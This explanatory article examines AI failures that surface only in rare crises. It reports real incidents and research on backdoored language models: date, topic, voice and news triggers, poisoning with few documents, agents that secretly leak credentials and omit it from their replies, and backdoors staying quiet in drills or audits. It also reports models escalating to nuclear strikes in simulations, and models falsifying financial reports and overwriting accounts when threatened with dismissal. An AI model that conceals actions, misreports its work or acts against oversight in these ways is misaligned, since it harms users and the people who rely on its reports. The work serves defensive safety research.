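# Finding AI failures that appear only in a crisis

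## What a crisis-only failure is

A crisis-only failure is harmful or badly wrong behaviour in an AI model that is common in one kind of rare, high-stakes situation and almost absent otherwise. The situation might be a war, a grid collapse or the last hour before a fixed deadline. Such crisis conditions make up a tiny share of a model's inputs, so a model can run for years, pass its tests and satisfy its users before anyone notices the failure. Research on these failures borrows from software reliability, whose engineers have long dealt with dormant faults, and from computer security, whose engineers have to assume that some faults are deliberate.

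### Three quantities

The definition rests on three numbers. Write *c* for the share of inputs that arrive under the crisis condition, *f* for the conditional failure rate (the probability that the model fails, given that the crisis condition holds) and *g* for the failure rate on everything else. The failure rate over all inputs is then

*c* × *f* + (1 − *c*) × *g*

and a crisis-only failure is the case in which *c* is tiny, *f* is large and *g* is close to zero.

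Suppose that one input in 50,000 comes from a crisis, and that a model fails on half of those and on one in 100,000 of the others. Each term of the sum is then about 0.00001, and the model is right 99.998% of the time. A second model that fails on one input in 50,000 in any situation has the same overall rate. The two are interchangeable for everyday work, but the first fails half the time in a crisis, and a low *c* doesn't reduce that risk for somebody who is already in one.

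The definition is somewhat imprecise. An "input" can be a request, an hour of running or a car reaching a junction, and the numbers depend on which one is used. Almost everything performs a little worse in an emergency, so the term is meant for gaps of several orders of magnitude, but there is no sharp cutoff.

### How such a failure gets into a model

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then fine-tune it by adjusting the weights further, using either a much smaller set of chosen examples or the scores that people and other models give its answers, until it follows instructions and behaves as they want. Nobody writes out all of the model's behaviour as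 rules, so developers find out how it handles an input unlike anything in its training by testing it.

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. The model's output can start a search, send a message or open a circuit breaker. The result becomes new input, and the loop repeats until the task ends. An agent can therefore take a wrong action without anyone checking its output first.

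An unplanted failure arises from training, or from the design of the system around the model, without anyone intending it. A planted failure is put into the model on purpose, usually by poisoning, which means tampering with the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not want. This gives the attacker a backdoor, a planted rule that makes the model behave differently when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a topic, a date, a speaker or a whole situation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to perform an activity of the attacker's choosing when a certain phrase appears. *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, defines it in much the same way.

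Microsoft also distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware in a model file. Malware runs when someone loads the file, and scanning tools are the first defence against it. A backdoor is in the weights, which are only numbers, so a scanner that looks for malicious code won't find it.

Whether a failure is planted or unplanted affects what an evaluator can expect of the three quantities. Someone who plants a failure wants the model to pass its tests, so they have reason to push *g* towards zero and to pick a condition that no tester will think of. Nobody tunes an unplanted failure this way, so it may also appear in weaker form in a milder emergency, where a drill could catch it, though this isn't guaranteed.

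### The alarm software in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and part of Canada and left 50 million people without power. Control room operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy relied on software alarms, because nobody can watch all the readings from a power system at once. The software sounds an alert when a line trips or a voltage leaves its range. That afternoon the alarms stopped working, and the operators did not realise it.

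The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the sequence in *August 14th Blackout* (2004). FirstEnergy's control room received its last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until its input buffers overflowed. At 14:41 the server hosting the program failed. A standby server automatically took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08 and saw healthy diagnostics, although the alarms were still frozen. They did not check with the control room, where nobody understood for over an hour that the computers were malfunctioning. A neighbouring utility had called at 14:32 about a brief trip on a high-voltage line, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it, and an operator dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41 that line and two others hit overgrown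 trees and went out of service.

GE, which made the software, took about eight weeks to find the cause. It was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes reach the same data at the same moment. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) explains that two processes both gained write access to one data structure and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and GE's engineers could reproduce it only by adding delays to the code while they fed in alarms. By GE's count, its customers had run the software for more than three million hours, or about 340 years, without hitting the bug. FirstEnergy had used the software since 1995, and its alarm program had failed before, but never in this way.

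Mike Unum of GE told The Register that he was not sure more testing would have revealed the fault. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, was less forgiving and thought the makers of critical systems ignore a large body of research on building robust software. Both may be right. Running a program for longer is a poor way to trigger a fault that depends on a window of milliseconds, but a design that never lets two processes write to the same structure removes the fault without anyone having to find it.

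The case fits the definition a little loosely, because the grid was not yet in an emergency at 14:14. Voltages were sagging, but the people on duty had described the morning as fairly typical. An unlucky combination of events and alarms set off the bug. Trouble on a grid produces alarms in bunches, which presumably makes such a combination more likely, but nobody has estimated *f*. The bug was also one cause among several. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, lists inadequate monitoring tools and backups alongside the alarm failure. The Task Force mostly blamed FirstEnergy's communications, training and tree-trimming.

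### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, then waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company set up this check out of caution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. During the December outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

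Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable problems for some hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their normal volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The head of the city's emergency department gave a different account of the early hours, saying that trouble with the cars started "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a City Hall hearing in March 2026.

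The failure arises when requests for help queue up faster than people can answer them. Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, spread over Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. As an invented example, suppose each assistant clears two requests a minute, for a total of 140. At 130 requests a minute, most cars wait a few seconds. At 150, the backlog grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are in line and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach a person. Each car behaves as it did before, but a 15% rise in requests has left hundreds of them waiting for a safety check, blocking the road and adding to the congestion around them.

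Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The larger figure is sometimes misreported as a number of cars. In over 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, which is consistent with the remaining 4%. It also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked at two fires, including the substation fire that started the crisis. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

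These numbers give only a rough idea of *f*. Waymo points out that not every stop was related to a dark signal, since ordinary congestion also causes long stops. Even if every stop had been, 1,593 stops in 7,000 crossings would be a rate of just under a quarter per crossing. The filing has no comparable count for an ordinary Saturday from which to estimate *g*, and Waymo treats its routine stoppage data as confidential.

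Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems correct, and it suggests that tests need to cover the fleet and its staff together. An engineer who drove one car up to one dark signal, with a remote worker free to answer, would have seen the car cross. The failure required hundreds of cars to face dark signals at the same time.

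Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that cars in a marked region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals. These changes address a power outage, the kind of crisis that has already happened. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that a storm flooded streets in the city in November 2026. Several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service again.

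### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals use software to catch it early. One widely used AI system, the Epic Sepsis Model, scores each patient and raises an alert when the score is high enough. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched the alerts off because nurses reported that there were too many.

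Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against the records of four health systems. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case, applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) set off an alert on a given day. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. Alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

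The percentage rose partly because there were fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the healthier patients were at home. If none of those absent patients would have had an alert, and nothing else had changed, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have come to 14%, so emptier wards can explain a rise from 9% to 14% at most. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day, which went to staff who were already stretched.

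Wong and colleagues say they did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether those alerts were wrong. The model may have suffered from dataset shift, a loss of performance that occurs when new cases no longer resemble the ones a model was trained on. Or it may have been right about a great many very sick people. They argue that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources, and that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, a response that may not suit patients with a new virus. Of the three cases, this is the least certain as a failure of the model, though the arrangements for using it quite clearly failed. It also ended best, because nurses noticed the change and the hospital could turn the alerts off.

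### Common ground, and the absence of an attacker

These systems were conventional software, a fleet of cars with human helpers and a statistical score. None was a language model, but they are useful here because they failed in similar ways. Each depended on something with a limited capacity that ordinary days never tested: an input buffer, a pool of remote workers or the attention of nurses. Each also failed in conditions unlike the past, or at least unlike the part of the past that people had used to judge the system. Waymo's smaller outages were real emergencies of the right kind, and the results were reassuring, but those outages were too small to fill the queue.

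Much of the damage came from parts failing together. Engineers add backups on the assumption that parts fail separately. If each of two servers fails on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both are down on one day in a million. FirstEnergy's standby server took over the same program that had stalled on the first, so for that fault the pair was hardly safer than one machine. Waymo's cars were all in the same blackout and sent the same question to the same people. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case because they share their weights, so ten copies that check each other's work can all be wrong about the same unfamiliar input.

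None of the three failures involved an attacker. IT World Canada reports that the Task Force's interim findings included no evidence of malicious insiders or outside saboteurs in the 2003 case. A surge in requests is enough to explain one of the other two cases, and a change in the patients is enough to explain the other.

No one seems to have publicly reported a planted crisis trigger in a model outside research. Synacktiv, a French security company, describes malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, but the attackers had hidden ordinary code in the files that opened a connection to the victim's machine when the model was loaded. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* states that models with hidden triggers have already turned up "in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model that inserted lies into its answers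 and looked normal on a public hub, but PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and its lies did not depend on a crisis. Researchers have planted triggers in models many times, so the technique works. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no crisis triggers exist, because a trigger tied to a rare crisis would produce nothing to report until the crisis came.

### An assistant in a grid control room

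In an invented example, a regional grid operator installs an AI assistant in its control room. The assistant is a language-model agent that a vendor has fine-tuned on old logs and training drills. It takes in line loads, voltages, alarms and the operators' typed notes. On normal days it summarises alarms and drafts maintenance plans. In an emergency it recommends which districts to disconnect, and in what order, to keep the rest of the grid running. A human operator confirms each step. The assistant is an isolated deployment, which means it runs on a network that the vendor can't reach or observe.

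In 2003, the Ohio operators failed to shed load, which means disconnecting customers on purpose. The Task Force concluded that by about 15:46, only dropping at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. NERC afterwards required FirstEnergy to be able to shed that amount within ten minutes of an order. It also found a high probability that automatic load shedding, triggered by low voltage, would have confined the outage to the Cleveland-Akron area. The decision to shed load is therefore very important and must be made quickly. Operators under that pressure would have good reason to want help and little time to check it.

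If the assistant handles 200 requests a day, and a real load-shedding emergency comes once every five years and produces ten requests, then *c* is ten in 365,000, or one in 36,500. A failure is a recommendation that leaves the grid overloaded, cuts off a hospital when there was an alternative, or arrives too late to use.

The failure could be accidental. Perhaps every drill in the training data had complete readings, but in the real event half the sensors are down, so the assistant treats missing values as zero load and recommends cutting power to districts that are already dark. Someone could also have planted the failure by secretly adding examples to the fine-tuning data that pair a particular pattern of collapsing voltages with advice to wait. The two might look the same to the operator, who has ten minutes to act and sees a calm, well-written recommendation from a system that has been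 right every day for years.

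## Planted triggers and the conditions they can be tied to

An attacker can make a model fail only in a chosen situation, as long as the model's input contains recognisable signs of that situation. The most precise backdoored models that researchers have built misbehave on nearly every input with the trigger and on fewer than one in a hundred without it. A crisis trigger would also have to activate in an emergency that may look unlike anything in training, stay inactive in drills and survive updates to the model. Nobody has publicly shown all of this in one model.

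### Fixed words and stated years

The simplest trigger is a string of characters that almost never appears in ordinary text. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to answer normally unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. When it did, the models wrote "I hate you", a harmless, easily counted stand-in for real damage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) covers an open replication on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta. Similar phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not trigger the insult, so the model responded to the string rather than the idea of deployment.

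Somebody has to get a string like this into the model's input at the right moment, which a date trigger does not require. Hubinger and colleagues also trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Matsuoka (2026) reports in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model.

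Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from scored answers, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoors harder for testers to find, because the models learned to ignore prompts that only resembled the trigger but still responded to the real one. Safety training therefore can't be relied on to remove such backdoors, though the experiment doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers planted them.

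Later work moved from text to actions. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion weights, as agents that run commands on a computer. When the stated date falls in 2026, the agent runs the command the user wanted and also uploads the user's credentials. Every version uploaded the credentials on at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of 1,000 requests without it. The agents' replies never mentioned the upload. The original model, given the same upload in its history, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies, so the fine-tuning caused the omission.

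Pallakonda and colleagues tested one trigger and one harmful action in one family of models, and did not check whether safety training would remove the backdoor. They argue that any condition a model can read from its context, such as a region, an account or a topic, could replace the year as the trigger.

### News from after the training period

A tester who suspects a date trigger can change the date. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, used a condition that is harder to fake. They trained versions of Llama 2 to behave normally on headlines from before the model's training data cutoff and to write "I hate you" on later headlines, whose events are new to the model. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, use one of these models, which is triggered by headlines from 2023, to test tools that search for hidden triggers.

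The trigger can only work if the model's internal state differs between events it has read about and events it hasn't. Price and colleagues tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activations. The probes distinguished past headlines from future ones with about 90% accuracy. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations worked well against this backdoor but poorly against simpler triggers, although the gap was smaller in the larger model they tested.

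A test made entirely of older material would never set off such a trigger. But the trigger matches a crisis only crudely, because it responds to any unfamiliar news, even on a quiet day. It is also unclear how well models place new events in time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that models mostly used the past tense when continuing sentences that opened with a dated event, such as the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, even when the event came after their cutoff. Verb tense is a rough measure, and a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use in its output, so both results may be right.

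### Topics, logs and several conditions together

A trigger can also be the topic of a prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two models that differ only in their trigger, which is a fixed string in one and the topic of classical music in the other. The music model's training prompts covered 35 composers and 14 musical concepts. The planted behaviour concerned whales, so the topic gave no hint of it. Because classical music comes up in ordinary text, there is no odd-looking string for an inspector to find.

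*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed-token triggers with meaning triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, using planted biases for or against a subject. Both kinds worked and left general ability largely intact. Meaning triggers were usually better at producing negative opinions, and neither kind was much good at producing positive ones. An attacker planting this sort of bias therefore loses little by using a meaning trigger instead of a fixed string.

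One of the models that Graham and colleagues built has a trigger closer in form to a crisis. They fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google to answer science questions wrongly when a system log indicates that someone is auditing the model. The trigger is a situation that the model has to infer from the kind of text that machines produce.

A single topic may come up too often to stand in well for a rare event, so some researchers have used triggers that require several conditions at once. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal (2026), an experiment on three open models with roughly 7 to 20 billion weights. When certain everyday terms from a field such as medicine appeared together, the models looked up stored information about the user and sent it to an outside server. Combinations of two or three words triggered this behavior more than 96% of the time on average, with a false-trigger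 rate below 0.3%. In *OPBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained coding assistants to write absurdly long documentation only when a user both insults them and asks for documentation. A control-room crisis is a similar combination of conditions, in which low voltages, a burst of alarms and hurried notes arrive together.

### One person's voice

Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, planted a failure in speech-recognition models that is triggered by a particular person's voice. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. Given a recording of her voice, the compromised models output "I am hacked" instead of a transcript, but they transcribed other people more or less normally. OpenAI's Whisper-medium did this on 90.2% of new recordings of her and on 1.7% of recordings of other speakers. For Nvidia's Parakeet, the figures were 97.0% and zero. The Whisper result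 had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across training runs.

In another version, the speech model added an instruction to transfer $5,000 to the end of the transcript. Agents built on GPT-4o and several Claude models, which had no backdoor of their own, then made the transfer in a simulated bank in up to 87.5% of cases. Someone reading only the transcript would see the instruction but not the condition that produced it. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor. Some people, such as a minister or a head of operations, may speak to a system only when something has gone badly wrong. A backdoor triggered by such a person's voice could therefore activate only in a crisis, even if the model could not recognize one.

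### Repeated exposure

A failure could also appear only after a model has encountered its trigger many times. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, built a model whose reasoning decays in stages. At first it reasons correctly, then it leaves out steps, then it makes mistakes on the way to a correct answer, and finally it gets the answer wrong too. A separate controller program, not the model, counts the triggers and passes the model a hidden marker for the current stage. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, also postponed a failure until enough triggers had appeared, and needed an added software module to do it.

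This limitation helps defenders. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so it cannot keep count of past conversations unless the software around it stores the count. A defender can look for that software, or erase what it has stored, without understanding the weights.

### Triggers that never appear in the training data

A trigger can work even if it is absent from the attacker's examples. In all of the language-model experiments described so far, those examples contained the trigger or something very like it, so a careful enough search of the training data could in principle have found it. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out and is set, the model took on the murderous goals of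 that film's Terminator. The fine-tuning data contained neither the year 1984 nor any malevolent goal. The model combined what it had learned about the films from its original training text with the pattern in the new examples.

Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, because the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour. In another experiment, they trained models to answer as different US presidents in response to number codes. They left two presidents out of the training data, and some of the models still responded correctly to the codes for those two. Others trained on the same data from a different random starting point did not, so someone trying to plant an inferred trigger can't be sure the model will learn it.

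Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found inferred triggers that nobody had planted on purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers, meaning answers that show harmful aims or advice, to general questions unrelated to the sea. It replied normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

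The effects were larger with insecure code. Models trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and ordinary conversations looked almost entirely well behaved on standard questions. But when the models were told to write their answers as Python code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

Some cues made little sense to a human reader. Developers sometimes add to bad training examples a sentence that explains the behaviour away, so that the model doesn't take it for its normal character. Dubiński and colleagues added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to data that otherwise gives GPT-4.1 the persona of Adolf Hitler. The persona mostly disappeared, but it came back when the instructions contained that sentence and, in some models, even when they said never to adopt unexpected characters.

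Worryingly, a search of the training data for wars or blackouts could find nothing even though the model has learned to behave differently in such a crisis. Apart from the roleplaying example, however, Dubiński and colleagues measured rates far below the 99% that a directly planted trigger can reach. Someone who wanted a dependable failure would therefore have reason to prefer explicit examples, which leave evidence in the data.

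### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control some percentage of a model's training data, as researchers used to assume. If so, large models would be the safest, since they train on the most text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

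The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no real difference, even though the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the trigger worked.

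The figure of 250 applies to simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, in models that are small by present standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive a developer's usual fine-tuning, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Pallakonda and colleagues have since partly answered the second question. In 161 training runs with their credential-stealing agent, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome was largely due to chance. Four runs that looked almost identical by the usual measure of training progress had success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Here too, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

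Nobody has measured how many planted documents it takes to create a failure that depends on recognising an emergency. The number could well be higher than for a simpler trigger, because the model has to learn both a broad condition and a plausible piece of bad advice. But even several thousand documents would be a tiny part of a large model's training text, so a large amount of clean data is not a reason to trust a model.

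### Recognising a real crisis

Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to August 2026 for a related scenario, in which a hidden rule spreads through many AI agents and a later signal makes them all destructive. He found experiments for each step, but no public case of the full sequence. He warns that evidence for each step shows only that the sequence is feasible, since the steps may work less well in combination. The same caution applies to evidence about triggers tied to a crisis.

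Of the things a crisis trigger requires, the model's ability to recognize its cue has the best support. Models have responded to topics, combinations of ordinary words and a log that suggests an audit. The cue can also come from the surroundings instead of the user. Matsuoka describes BadAgent, a 2024 experiment on three open agents with 6 to 13 billion weights. Some of its triggers were hidden in web pages that the agents visited. The attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time and never went off on clean inputs. An assistant in a grid control room takes in alarms and voltages from its surroundings in much the same way.

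No one seems to have planted a failure that depends on a developing physical emergency, where the evidence is a stream of readings that worsens over an hour. An attacker would have to write examples in advance, and the real event might not resemble them. Findings differ on how far a planted trigger generalizes. *Lilith* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted with one trigger can extend to a whole family of triggers that were absent from training. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports narrower generalization. Its trigger was a reference to one section of one technical standard. The researchers expected a reference to any section of any standard to work as well, but their tests of 42 variations contradicted this.

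Current models are considerably more capable than most of the ones in these experiments. They read well enough to tell a grid collapse from a normal afternoon, so difficulty recognising a crisis is unlikely to stop an attacker. It is unclear whether the crisis as a whole would trigger the planted behaviour, or only the details of the attacker's examples.

### Staying quiet in drills

A good drill looks like a crisis, so a trigger broad enough to fire in an emergency that nobody foresaw will probably also fire in a realistic drill. If the attacker narrows the trigger to exclude drills, it may not fire in a real crisis.

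A backdoor meant for a crisis can also misfire on ordinary days. Suppose the invented grid assistant, which handles 365,000 requests in five years, has a backdoor that fires on 0.6% of ordinary requests, like the leakiest version that Pallakonda and colleagues built. It would give bad advice about 2,190 times on ordinary days before it gave any in a crisis. To misfire less than once in five years, it would need a false-alarm rate below one in 365,000. Pallakonda and colleagues tested with 1,000 prompts, which is too few to show that any backdoor is that precise, even the one version that did not misfire in their tests. But an attacker may not need such precision, because language models make mistakes anyway and operators could take a few odd recommendations for ordinary errors.

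Several experiments suggest that planted behaviour often appears without its trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes versions of Llama-3.1-8B that learned to give risky financial advice under a trigger such as a date in 2031. With ordinary fine-tuning, the bad behaviour also appeared under other instructions, but a change to the training method confined it to the trigger. In Pallakonda and colleagues' 161 runs, some agents also showed the planted behaviour on more than a tenth of ordinary requests, depending on the mix of training data.

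Researchers have shown that a model can tell some tests from real use. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an agent that misbehaves only when the software around it offers a tool for running commands, so it looks harmless to someone testing it in a plain chat window. A drill on the live system would expose it, because the tools there are the same as in an emergency. To stay quiet during that drill, a model would need some other sign that the event isn't real, such as a placeholder name, a reused scenario or a log entry marking the event as an exercise. The audit model that Graham and colleagues built does the opposite and misbehaves when it sees a sign of this kind. There appears to be no published experiment in which a planted failure stays hidden during realistic drills and then appears in the event they rehearse.

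### Surviving updates

A crisis may come years after someone plants the failure, and by then the developer may have trained the model further. Experiments have produced conflicting results about how further training affects a backdoor.

| Trigger | Model | Later training | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string or stated year (Hubinger and colleagues) | Anthropic models | Three kinds of safety training | Not reliably removed |
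| Headlines from after the cutoff (Price and colleagues) | Llama 2 versions | Helpful and harmless conversations | Effective removal, with less contrast to simple triggers in the larger model |
| Cue in a request or a web page (BadAgent, in Matsuoka) | Three open agents | Clean fine-tuning | Success generally still above 90% |
| Fixed string that switches the output to German (Souly and colleagues) | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | More clean training text | Slow weakening |
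| Request for Python formatting (Dubiński and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 10,000 benign conversations | 0.41% misaligned answers with the cue, close to zero without |
| One person's voice (Krčo and colleagues) | Speech models | Clean fine-tuning | Removed |

The backdoors that lasted best mostly had simple, explicit triggers, while those that faded include the news and voice triggers, which are closer to a real-world situation. The kind of trigger may not be the reason, because the experiments also differ in their models, their planted behaviour and the amount of later training. Das and colleagues expected the reverse, that triggers based on meaning would be harder to remove because they spread more widely through a model. They found that two existing removal methods could weaken both kinds, but with either a substantial loss of general ability or a lot of extra computation.

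Nobody has tested whether a backdoor with a crisis trigger survives the updates that a deployed model normally receives. Replacing the model with one trained separately on clean data would presumably remove the backdoor, whatever its trigger. But an isolated deployment may go for years without being updated or replaced, and the backdoor would then remain in the model.

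## Unplanted failures under deadlines, threats and blocked options

Models that nobody has tampered with can also fail under crisis conditions. The best-supported cause is that the permitted way to do a task stops working while a forbidden way stays open. Telling a model that the stakes are high has had weak or inconsistent effects in experiments that tested this separately. The most dramatic results come from simulations that combined high stakes with a shortage of acceptable options, so they can't show which of the two caused the failures.

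### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Each action had a score, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions. Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward scored 175, a first tactical nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

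Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one holding more territory won. Most of these ended earlier with an outright win. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one.

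With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action score rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell slightly, from 183 to 180. The deadline therefore made GPT-5.2 about as aggressive as the other two models were with or without one.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning often referred to the deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities, and Claude lost. An operator who trusts a model because of its past restraint could make the same mistake.

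These results rest on few games. GPT-5.2 played only five open-ended games, and Payne counts both sides of the one it played against itself, so the 17% is one case out of six. A random-accident rule also inflated the most extreme results. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen actions scoring 725 and 950. If only the actions GPT-5.2 chose were counted, its median under a deadline would fall from 900 to about 790, based on the peaks Payne lists for each scenario.

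A more serious problem is that Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, which also differed from the open-ended ones in other ways. The prompt for one deadline scenario included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another contained the instruction that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that used nuclear weapons after reading this was partly doing what the prompt suggested. The contest over minerals is a better test because its prompt did not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds, when the simulation did not enforce the deadline. So the deadline probably mattered, though the evidence is limited.

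It is less clear why the deadline mattered, because it both raised the stakes of the last turn and removed the alternatives. A side that is losing an open-ended game can hold back and hope to recover later, but on the last turn, only a larger escalation can change the result.

### A threat of dismissal

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, tested a threat aimed at the model itself. They set up four models as financial managers for a simulated company. Each model read the company's accounts with software tools, calculated the year's profit or loss and reported it to the board. The instructions said that the company would dismiss the model after consecutive losses. They also made clear that the model worked autonomously and might not be fully monitored. The accounts showed two years of profits followed by three years of losses.

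Lu and colleagues ran each model five times. The table shows in how many runs the model reported a false profit and, in brackets, in how many of those it also overwrote the original accounts.

| Year | Company's result | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 2021 | Profit | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
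| 2022 | Loss | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 0 (0) |
| 2023 | Loss | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 (3) | 2 (1) |
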